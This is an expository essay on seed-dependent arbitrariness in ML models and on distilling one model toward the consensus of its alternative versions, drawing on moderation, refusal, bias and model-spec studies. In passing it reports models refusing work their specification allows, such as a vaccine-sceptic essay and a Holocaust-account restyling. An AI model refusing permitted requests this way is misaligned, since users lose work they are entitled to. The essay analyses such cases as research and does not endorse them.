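# Training one AI model to match what its alternative versions would have done

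## What are a model's alternative versions, and what would it mean to match them?

Training a machine-learning model involves chance. Had its developers repeated the process with a different random number at the start, they would have got a model that was about as accurate overall but answered some inputs differently. Researchers have tried several ways to make a model depend less on chance by training it to match the combined answers that such alternative versions would have given. This dependence is hardest to defend when an answer rests on a value judgment, such as whether a post is hateful or whether a chatbot should refuse a request.

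Content moderation is a clear example. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower task) a language model that detects toxic text. They did this 40 times on the same data, changing one number between runs. They discarded five versions that did worse than a published detector and treated the other 35 as equally good. On roughly a third of the test posts, at least two of those 35 gave opposite verdicts. The researchers imagine a piece of journalism that the model takes down if trained with the number 1 but leaves up if trained with the number 42, and they compare this to a judge who flips a coin. Nobody can tell from the deployed model alone which of its verdicts another run would have reversed.

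The number is the *seed*, which fixes the random choices of a training run. Here those choices were the starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. A *version* of a model is any model that the same process could equally well have produced with another seed, or with some other setting nobody had a reason to prefer. An *arbitrary output* is one that would have differed under another version no worse than the deployed one. Such an output can still be correct. The model that leaves the article up may well be right, but Gomez and colleagues object even then, because they think a rule should have decided the matter. A *value-laden input* is one whose right answer depends on what is good, fair, harmful or permitted, and not on fact alone. An *ensemble* combines the outputs of several versions into one.

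### From many good models to arbitrary decisions

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the phenomenon its best-known name, the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses to the same event tell very different stories. He had trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could also produce a quite different decision tree. Breiman worried about what this meant for explanation. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that the effect implied statisticians could not determine which model had generated their data. But he also mentioned aggregating many competing models as a possible fix. In his example, which involved telling toxic chemicals from harmless ones, the aggregate was more stable and more accurate than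 a single model.

Engineers saw the same effect when routine product updates flipped predictions for no gain. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues used the name *churn* for the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Churn can't be worked out from accuracy alone. If one model is right on 90% of cases and its successor on 91%, churn may be as low as 1%, if the successor only repairs mistakes, or as high as 19%, if the two err on entirely different cases. The paper also describes an early attempt to account for a model's alternatives during training. The method trains a model on a random 80% of the data with a few input features missing, trains the next one on a fresh random draw while pulling it towards the previous one, and repeats this 30 times before the first release. Across three datasets and three algorithms, churn between the released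 model and its successor fell in all nine cases, by 14% to 46%, with little change in accuracy. The method copies the earlier model only where that model was right, which is easy to check when predicting which news stories become popular but much harder in a moral dispute.

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) focus on the people affected by a model's predictions. They define *predictive multiplicity* as the existence of competing models that are almost equally accurate but conflict on individual cases. In data on criminal reoffending, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one changed the prediction for more than 17% of people. Their toy example has 100 data points in four groups of 25, at the corners of a square, and a classifier that must separate "plus" from "minus" with a straight line. Opposite corners have the same correct label and adjacent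 corners have different ones, so no straight line gets all four corners right. Four different lines get three right, but each misses a different corner, so the prediction for every point depends on which line is chosen.

| Corner | Correct | Line A | Line B | Line C | Line D | Majority of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| (0,1) | + | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1,0) | + | + | − | + | + | + |
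| (1,1) | − | + | − | − | − | − |

Each line is 75% accurate, any two of them disagree on half the points, and every point gets a different answer from at least one of them. The final column is an addition to the original example. Each line errs on a different corner, so a majority vote is right everywhere. But no single straight line can get all four corners right, so one trained to imitate the vote must still get a corner wrong. The consensus can therefore be more accurate than every version, yet impossible for one model of the same kind to match. Neural networks can fit far more complex patterns than straight lines can, so this limit matters less for them, but the student still has to be flexible enough to represent the consensus.

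Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so a low error rate limits churn, but only on the kind of data used to measure it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the developers kept out of training. If the pipeline selects models by that score alone, its choice among them is arbitrary. They ran stress tests, using inputs designed to probe behaviour that the ordinary score misses, in applications from medical imaging to language processing. Changing the seed alone was enough to change the results, so choices made for convenience, such as how to set the starting weights, affected how the models would behave in real use.

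Their paper also distinguishes this failure from one in which the training data mislead every run in the same way. For example, a skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. This is a *shared error*, a mistake that most or all versions make, so combining versions cannot remove it.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) connected these strands in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*. They found that the inputs on which models that perform almost equally well disagree often include most of the inputs whose predictions change in a later update. A developer who compares versions before release can therefore anticipate many of these changes.

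### Probabilities, loss and distillation

Training lowers a number called the *loss*, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. The output is usually a probability for each possible answer. A moderation model might give 0.7 to "toxic" and 0.3 to "not toxic", and a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

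Versions can therefore differ even where their verdicts agree. In an example from *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two models make the same yes-or-no predictions throughout, but one puts a certain individual's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Similarly, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) compares five image classifiers, each about 76% accurate, whose probabilities can vary a great deal even on pictures that all five label correctly. Churn misses such differences. The usual measure for them is the *KL divergence*, which for two distributions *p* and *q* over the possible answers *y* is

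$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they become more different. It also depends on their order. For the two risk estimates above, it is about 0.24 (in natural logarithms) when the 9.3% model is *p* and about 0.34 when the other model is *p*.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used this measure, token by token, to track how far apart language models with different seeds were during training. The models first converged sharply, then diverged, then slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster and the smallest never did, so scale seems to help. But models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on the rare words and content words that a moral verdict usually depends on.

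*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher, typically with the KL divergence between them as the loss. When the teacher is an ensemble, its combined output is the *consensus target*. A student that matched this target perfectly would answer as the ensemble does but take only as much compute to run as one model.

### What can vary, and which alternatives count

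The seed is the least controversial source of variation, and it controls several kinds of randomness. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated them by training pools of 100 networks in which only one varied at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the network during training). The starting weights caused most of the disagreement on tabular data, but the differences between the sources were much smaller on images. Fine-tuning runs of a language model normally start from the same pretrained weights, so changing the seed varies less than a full retraining would. Experiments that change only the fine-tuning seed therefore probably understate how much chance went into the model.

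A model's values also vary with the seed. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its experiments on party-political leaning with three seeds and three language models. Training on unbalanced data produced an amplified lean each time, but individual answers could differ between runs on the same data.

Even with a fixed seed, training may not produce the same model each time, because software and hardware introduce small variations. For example, processors working in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. People's choices also create alternative versions. Developers could have collected a different sample of data, the kind of change that altered Breiman's trees, or had other annotators label it. They could have chosen other hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step, that worked equally well. Where the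 labels apply a written rule, they also depend on how annotators interpret it. If a policy bans "attacks" on a group but doesn't specify whether sarcasm counts, the annotators have to decide.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, sorts design choices into three types by the reason behind them. Developers make an intentional choice for its known effect, such as adding a penalty to reduce bias. They make a conventional choice out of habit or convenience, such as using a popular architecture without asking whether it suits the task. An arbitrary choice has an effect nobody can foresee, and the review's standard example is the random seed. According to the review, most real choices are mixtures of these types.

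What the consensus means depends on which choices vary across the alternative versions. If only the seed varies, the consensus is the typical answer of a model trained on these data, with these annotators and this reading of the policy, and it keeps any slant in them. If annotators and readings vary too, the answer depends on fewer accidents, but someone must make a value judgment about which other annotators and readings to include and how much weight to give each. And if the pool varies a choice that somebody made on purpose and for a reason, averaging partly undoes that choice. Gomez and colleagues draw a similar distinction. In their view, conflicts that came from clear and explainable differences in decision-making, as between judges who interpret a law differently, would not violate due procedure in the same way. A sensible test is whether anyone would defend the choice if challenged.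 No one would defend a particular seed, whereas a reading of the policy would go undefended only if nobody had noticed there was a choice.

"No worse" also needs a definition. Marx and colleagues advise a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment. They then search that set for conflicts by looking, for each person, for the most accurate model that would reverse the prediction. This search can find models that no ordinary training run would produce. Retraining can instead miss conflicts, because any finite sample of models underestimates the conflict in the full set, as Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*. Retraining is still the better guide for matching alternative versions, because the relevant models are those the training process would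 have produced, and a model that exists only in principle should count for little.

### The proposal and the objection

The proposal is to train one model to give the answers its versions would give in combination, so that no output hangs on a choice nobody had a reason to make. There are five main ways to carry it out:

- Distillation from an ensemble trains several versions and then a student on their consensus target.
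- An *agreement regulariser* is a term in the loss that penalises differences between the outputs of models in training together.
- *Self-ensembling* averages over checkpoints (saved stages of training), weights or random perturbations within one run, to avoid the cost of several.
- Averaged *reward models* pool the scores of several models that learned from human or AI preferences to grade answers, and those scores then steer the training of a language model.
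- Majority-vote rewards have a language model answer the same question many times and reward it for the commonest answer.

Majority-vote rewards use repeated samples from one model in place of its alternative versions, but the two are not equivalent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) put 2,939 everyday moral conflicts to four language models several times. Each model's verdicts varied on some conflicts but not others, and changes to the wording most easily flipped the verdicts on the conflicts where they varied. Repeated sampling can find cases where a model's verdict is inconsistent, but it can't find a case where the model always gives the same verdict and a version trained with another seed would always give the opposite one.

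The objection is that versions can share an error, and that when they disagree, the smaller group may be right. Training towards the consensus would then remove correct answers along with accidental ones. An answer that fewer than half of the versions give is a *minority judgment*. Based on Gomez and colleagues' figures, the minority on a typical contested post is about 14% of the versions, or five of their 35 models. The vote count is the same whether those five reached their verdict only because of an unlucky shuffle of the data or because they alone recognized that a slur in the post is a quotation.

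## How often do versions disagree on value-laden inputs?

The rate of disagreement depends partly on how many versions one compares. Gomez and colleagues found that 34.2% of toxicity verdicts depended on the seed, counting every post on which any two of their 35 versions disagreed. Adding a version can raise that count but never lower it. Churn, the share of verdicts that differ between two versions picked at random, averaged 8.3% and doesn't grow as versions are added. So one retraining would have changed about one verdict in twelve, while about one in three would have changed in at least one of a few dozen retrainings.

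### Toxicity verdicts

Gomez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second detector trained on other data to check that the result wasn't specific to one model. They kept 16 of its 20 versions, and at least two of these disagreed on 23.9% of posts. Churn was 6.9%. Part of the drop from 34.2% to 23.9% may come from comparing fewer versions, so churn is the fairer way to compare the two detectors.

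The test posts were harder to classify than those a platform usually sees, so churn on everyday traffic is probably lower. Several of the collections were built to challenge detectors, for instance with implied hostility. On one of them, the published detector used for comparison got only 58% of posts right, which is little better than guessing. Disagreement also reveals only a small part of the error on that collection. Churn there was 8.4%, so if the versions were about as accurate as that detector, any two of them were both wrong on about 38% of the posts.

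Gomez and colleagues compared disagreement among versions with disagreement among people, using two collections that recorded the labels of several human annotators. They called a post clear if all its annotators agreed. The versions disagreed more on unclear posts, but they also gave conflicting verdicts on some clear ones. Such conflicts were rare when the detector's training data had included the collection. Some of the verdicts that depend on the seed are therefore on posts that people don't find hard to judge.

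Versions also conflicted more often on posts targeting some groups than others. With the first detector, they conflicted on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ posts and about 30% of posts attacking women or men. With the second, the rate for racist posts was more than twice the rate for posts attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues call this discrimination because some groups get less dependable protection from abuse. They add that groups whose own slang resembles abuse may also have legitimate posts removed by chance. The first detector's five-point gap is modest and could arise because some kinds of hostility are harder to recognise. Gomez and colleagues would still object, because they think people are entitled to the same rule-based treatment whatever the cause of the gap.

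### Refusals

Chatbots write free text rather than giving one of two verdicts as a toxicity detector does, so researchers usually have another model judge whether a chatbot refused. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used this method on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two datasets, each with about 14,600 ordinary instructions and answers and nothing about safety, and repeated every combination with five seeds. They then gave each resulting version 440 unsafe requests, on subjects from insults and crime to medical and legal advice, and scored its harmfulness as the share it fulfilled.

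Fine-tuning on harmless data raised the score in every case, but the size of the rise depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data for the same time scored either 0.73 or 0.82. A gap of nine points means that the two versions treated at least 40 of the 440 requests differently, and possibly many more, since differences in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. However, this case seems to come from tests at a *temperature* of 0.7. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into choosing each next token. At zero the model always takes the most likely token, and at 0.7 it often doesn't. If so, some of the gap comes from randomness in answering rather than in training. The score also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single fine-tuned model five times at that temperature.

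All five versions of each model also started from the same pretrained weights, so comparing them misses the variation that comes from pretraining, which is larger. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that per-prompt non-refusal rates correlate at 0.984 between models that differ only in post-training seed and at 0.811 between models that differ in pretraining seed. Almost no developer can afford to repeat pretraining just to find out which refusals it would change.

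Differences between models can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes six branches of one pretraining run that split only in its final stretch. After the same supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), they scored within a few points of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. But after all six went through the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, the branch labelled "safety" refused significantly more often than four of the other five. The branches had seen different data, so they are not versions in the strict sense. Still, a developer who compared them before preference training would have called them interchangeable, so the judgment that a version is "no worse than the deployed one" depends on when the developer makes it.

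### Biases and political leanings

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests models for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice of the kind psychologists have found in people. Some are close to value judgments, such as in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group) and status-quo bias (preferring things as they are). The paper measures each bias by comparing a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt that contains a nudge. For anchoring, for example, the neutral prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where zero means the nudge had no systematic effect and a positive score means it worked as it does on people.

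Two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, were fine-tuned on two instruction datasets with three seeds each. The table gives some of the scores, with accuracy on a general knowledge test in the last row.

| | OLMo, run 1 | OLMo, run 2 | OLMo, run 3 | T5, run 1 | T5, run 2 | T5, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| In-group bias | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |
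| Stereotyping | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.23 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Halo effect | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Knowledge test | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Two runs of T5 showed almost no in-group bias and the third showed a great deal, although all three scored the same on the knowledge test. In OLMo, status-quo bias changed direction between runs. These two biases varied more than most, and Itzhak and colleagues describe the overall effect of the seed as mild, which seems to understate it a little. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between the three OLMo runs in the table averages about 0.10, and for 22 of the 32 the mean score is no further from zero than that. For many of these biases, then, a single run can't establish whether the model has the bias at all.

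Averaging scores over three seeds helped somewhat. The means correlated with the scores of the models' original, fully fine-tuned releases at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. All fine-tuned versions of a base model therefore share some bias that comparing them won't reveal.

Few studies compare moral or political answers across training seeds. The most direct evidence on politics is in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, which used American survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently. The researchers trained models on mixtures of the two parties' answers. A model's score was the share of its answers that matched the Democratic majority, out of those that matched either party's majority. Across three seeds, the standard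 deviation of this score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the training method. Training data affects a model's overall lean far more than the seed does. Changing the mixture moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99.

The training method also mattered. After a first round of supervised fine-tuning, some runs continued with fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and others with rewards for answers the model generated. Results varied more with the second method in all three models tested, though in one the difference was tiny. A likely reason is that different seeds lead the model to generate different answers, which earn different rewards and so push training in different directions.

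Versions with a similar overall lean can still answer individual questions differently, just as versions with equal accuracy can. We can therefore infer little from the standard deviations above about how often a user would get a different answer to a particular question from another version.

### Versions, samples and wordings

A language model can also give different answers to the same question when someone simply asks again. To tell this apart from disagreement between versions, suppose that version *v* refuses a certain request with probability $p_v$, and write $\bar p$ for the average of these probabilities over all versions. Take one answer from each of two randomly chosen versions, and compare how often they differ with how often two answers from a single version differ:

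$$\underbrace{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{two versions}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[2p_v(1-p_v)\big]}_{\text{one version, asked twice}}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_v).$$

Disagreement between versions is due to training only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement among repeated answers from one version. If half the versions always refuse and half always comply, answers from two randomly chosen versions differ half the time, while repeated answers from one version never differ. If every version refuses half the time, both rates are one half and the choice of version makes no difference. An experiment that takes a single answer from each version can't distinguish these cases.

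Even a single model's answers to the same request can vary noticeably. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four mid-sized chat models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five seeds. The seeds controlled random choices during answer generation, not training. A judging model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests got more than one label. Even at a temperature of zero, where the answers should be identical, the labels changed on 5–12% of requests, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. Any churn measured by comparing single answers from different versions should be compared with this variation within one model.

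Larsen also found that unstable requests clustered where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The requests were grouped by keyword matching, and 15 is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it's debatable whether reciting song lyrics hurts anyone.

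Wording matters at least as much, especially for opinions. In the study of party leanings, the researchers put the same survey questions to three off-the-shelf chat models in five formats. On average, switching from one format to another changed the chosen answer on 28–51% of questions, and reversing the order of the options had the largest effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that instability under repeated asking correlated only modestly with instability under rewording (0.23 to 0.49 across its four models), so repeated sampling is a fairly weak guide to how a model will react to rewording.

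*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tested language models fine-tuned on eight datasets. The models took the test, a popular 62-item questionnaire that places people on a political map, about 3,000 times. Their scores shifted with prompt wording and fine-tuning, but possibly not with the settings for generating answers. Surprisingly, whether the fine-tuning text was political made no significant difference. If training on text unrelated to politics moves a model's place on the map, part of that movement is a side effect no developer intended, so it is arbitrary in much the same way as the effect of a seed.

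### Gaps in the written rules

Some disagreement starts before training, in the rules a model is supposed to follow. Several developers publish a specification or constitution, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where these documents don't determine what a model should do. They had language models write over 300,000 requests in which two legitimate values conflict, such as doing the task as told and serving the client's business. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered every request. Another model then scored each answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value)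 to 6 (strongly favours it).

The measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever of the two values divides the models more. When it is 1.5 or above, at least two models must differ by at least three points, the distance from neutral to an extreme. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

The 70,000 figure doesn't measure how often a retrained model would answer differently, because the twelve models are not versions of one another and the requests were written to provoke conflict. The models differ in size, training data and what their developers wanted. The more useful result comes from five OpenAI models that share a specification. Three judge models read the specification and voted on whether each answer complied. They faulted all five models on 0.7% of the requests where the models largely agreed, and on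 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. More varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so the higher rate probably reflects a problem in the specification itself. It includes instructions both to assume that users mean well and to avoid enabling harm, and for some requests every possible answer breaks one of these rules.

Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they comply with the specification either. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification says no topic is off limits.

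The judges also interpreted the specification differently. Any two of them agreed on 68–77% of answers, and their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user asked for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in youth slang and emojis, and the model declined. Two judges disagreed about the refusal, each with a reasonable reading of the specification. One approved because a conscientious employee may push back against a request that isn't in the user's interest. The other faulted the refusal because the specification lets users transform material they supply.

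During training, somebody has to choose between such readings, usually without noticing. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) uses the term "alignment discretion" for the freedom annotators have to decide which of two answers is better when principles conflict or don't settle the matter. It found an excessive amount of discretion in two widely used collections of human preferences, and that reward models trained on such preferences can closely mirror the annotators' discretion.

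He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured the ambiguity rule by rule. They rewrote 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude as direct commands and asked five open models whether answers in real chatbot conversations obeyed them. For a rule *c* and a conversation *s*, disagreement is the entropy of the judges' verdicts,

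$$D_c(s)=-\sum_y P_c^s(y)\log_2 P_c^s(y),$$

where $P_c^s(y)$ is the share of judges who give verdict *y*. It is zero when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules it was over 85%: one requires the answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and the other to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

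Much of this disagreement may be about how to apply the rule when equality isn't relevant, rather than about moral values. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality. If someone asks for a pasta recipe, a literal reader may say that a recipe that doesn't mention equality breaks the rule, while a practical reader may say it doesn't, even if they fully agree about equality.

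The effect of rewording the rules supports this reading. In a second experiment, He and colleagues gave one judge model twelve instructions for interpreting rules, most of them taken from the canons that courts use to read statutes. They then had another model rewrite the five rules on which the judgments varied most across instructions. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" (along with slavery and cruelty) became a command not to promote or condone them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A pasta recipe arguably breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. However, a neutral description of torture could satisfy the new rule and break the old one, so part of the gain in consistency came from dropping the requirement to oppose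 torture.

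## Should the single model match the average, the majority or something else?

Training a single model to match its alternative versions requires a rule for combining their answers. The usual rules are to average the versions' probabilities, average the logarithms of those probabilities, or count votes. These rules can produce opposite answers from the same five versions.

### Where the targets come from

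Suppose *k* versions give the distributions $p_1,\dots,p_k$ over the possible answers, and we want one distribution *q* to represent them all by being as close to them as possible on average. If we measure closeness by KL divergence, the target depends on the order of the divergence's two arguments.

With the versions first, the average divergence splits into two parts:

$$\frac1k\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,q)+\frac1k\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad \bar p=\frac1k\sum_i p_i.$$

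The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals $\bar p$. The best target is therefore $\bar p$, the arithmetic mean of the versions' probabilities.

With *q* first, the sum becomes

$$\frac1k\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,g)-\log Z,\qquad g(y)=\frac1Z\prod_i p_i(y)^{1/k},$$

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities in *g* add up to one. Now the minimum is at *g*, the normalised geometric mean. To compute it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove both results.

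The two targets differ because each order penalises a different error. Putting the versions first heavily penalises *q* for giving almost no probability to an answer that some version favours, while putting *q* first heavily penalises it for favouring an answer that some version almost rules out. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the arithmetic mean to a logical "or" and the geometric mean to a logical "and".

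A majority vote counts only each version's top answer. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) fits voting and averaging into the same scheme by defining the consensus as the answer with the smallest average loss against the versions. The choice of loss therefore determines the rule. A loss of one for a mismatch and zero for a match gives the majority vote, squared differences give the arithmetic mean, and absolute differences give the median.

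Developers can also choose a rule without noticing. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, study a language model that learns from several teachers. If the student trains on answers the teachers wrote, its target is their arithmetic mean. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself and the teachers supply the probability they would have given each token. Its target is then the geometric mean. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses this fact to save work: it computes one loss against the teachers' geometric mean, in place of a separate loss for each teacher. (Di and colleagues call the on-policy order "reverse" KL. Lee and colleagues call the same order "forward", so the names alone are not a safe guide.)

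### Four versions against one

Suppose five versions of a moderation model judge whether to permit or remove a post. Four give "permit" a probability of 0.6 and the fifth gives it 0.01. The majority verdict is "permit". The arithmetic mean is (4 × 0.6 + 0.01)/5 = 0.482, which slightly favors removal. With only two possible answers, taking the geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These are 0.405 for each of the first four versions and −4.595 for the fifth. Their average is −0.595, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.356, so the fifth version tips both means toward removal.

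The table shows what happens as the fifth version becomes more certain.

| Fifth version's probability of "permit" | Majority | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | permit | 0.540 | 0.539 |
| 0.12 | permit | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| 0.01 | permit | 0.482 | 0.356 |
| 0.0001 | permit | 0.480 | 0.180 |

One version in five can't bring the arithmetic mean below 0.48 here, however sure it is. But it can bring the geometric mean to zero by giving "permit" a probability of zero, which Lee and colleagues call a veto. The same sensitivity can block harmful content or let it through. If four versions lean slightly towards removing a post and the fifth is 99% sure that it's fine, the geometric mean leaves the post up.

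The case for the geometric mean is that an expert's confidence can be informative. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) favours it because it gives weight to an expert's judgement that something is very unlikely. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which one expert puts an outcome at 0.001 and another at 0.5. The geometric mean is about 0.03 and the arithmetic mean is about 0.25. If the second expert has no idea, 0.03 seems the more sensible summary. Di and colleagues similarly find that the geometric mean can preserve more of a confident teacher's view when the other teachers are uninformative. But they also show that one misleading teacher can suppress a correct answer by giving it a very low probability, whereas the arithmetic mean still counts the expert's probability in proportion to the expert's weight.

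This argument is weaker for versions than for experts. Experts may have seen different evidence, so one who is nearly certain may know something the others don't. Versions that differ only in their seed were trained on the same data. If one is far more confident than the rest, the difference is more likely to come from chance than from knowledge, and a rule that lets it override four others brings back the randomness that the consensus was meant to remove. This favours the arithmetic mean, the vote or the median (0.6 in the example) over the geometric mean. The argument for giving a confident version more influence is stronger if the versions were trained on different data or by different annotators.

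With more than two possible answers, the geometric mean can also produce a compromise. Suppose one version gives "permit" 0.69, "add a warning" 0.30 and "remove" 0.01, and another gives the same numbers in reverse. The arithmetic mean is 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the warning comes last. The geometric mean is about 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, so the warning comes first, though it was neither version's top answer. *DemoPSD* (2026), which blends a teacher's distribution with the student's own, uses a geometric blend partly because the arithmetic mean of two distributions that peak in different places can be a diffuse mixture of both. Whether a compromise is better than either original answer depends on the case, since a warning label may satisfy both sides while a partial answer to a medical question may help nobody.

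Accuracy doesn't settle the choice. Razafindralambo and colleagues score a distribution by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. They prove that, on every input, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the rules between them in a standard family all score at least as well as the versions do on average. Rules in that family outside this range can do worse. In the five-version example, the versions' average score corresponds to a probability of 0.26 if "permit" is correct and 0.48 if "remove" is. The geometric mean gives the correct answer a probability of 0.36 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and the arithmetic mean gives it 0.48 and 0.52.

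They also tested ensembles of ten networks that differed in starting weights and data order. The best rule lay between the two means for skin-lesion images, nearer the arithmetic mean for film reviews, and slightly beyond the arithmetic mean for everyday pictures. These tasks had agreed labels, so a developer could tune the rule to them. A disputed moral question may have no such labels, and choosing the rule then means deciding how much one confident objection should count.

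### Answers longer than one word

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, so the versions' probabilities can be averaged over whole answers or at each next token. Di and colleagues show that taking the arithmetic mean over whole answers still makes the next-token probabilities an average over the versions, but the weights change as the answer grows, with more weight going to versions that were more likely to have written the text so far.

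Suppose one version begins its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. Once the answer has begun with "Sorry", the first version gets 90% of the weight for the next token, so the consensus usually continues the refusal. If a developer instead gives both versions equal weight at every token, the resulting model can start to refuse and then switch to complying, because the permissive version still has half the weight.

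Di and colleagues show that applying the geometric mean to whole answers can favour a wrong opening when the answers are long, because the probability of an opening then depends on how the versions would continue from it. The geometric mean gives high weight only to text that all the versions are likely to write. For example, two versions might each help with a request 60% of the time and refuse it 40% of the time. Both refuse with the same stock sentence, but each words its help in its own way. If their distributions for each sentence of help overlap by a factor of 0.8, the overlap over ten sentences is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Help then has a weight of 0.6 × 0.11 and refusal has a weight of 0.4, so the combined probability of refusal is about 86%, although both versions usually help. Averaging the log-probabilities separately at each token avoids this particular distortion, because the choice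 between helping and refusing then depends only on the probabilities of the opening tokens.

### Sampling from the consensus

A student that matches its target exactly still needs a way to turn probabilities into an answer. Suppose 70% of versions always permit a request and 30% always refuse it. If the developer deploys a single version, chance determines the answer once, during training, and every user gets the same answer. A student that matches the arithmetic mean gives "permit" a probability of 0.7, so if it samples its answers, chance determines the answer again on every query.

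Two users with the same request would then get different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, exactly as often as two randomly chosen versions would have disagreed. The training has moved the disagreement into a single model without reducing it. Lee and colleagues call the arithmetic mean a "random dictatorship" because sampling from it is the same as picking one version at random and letting it answer.

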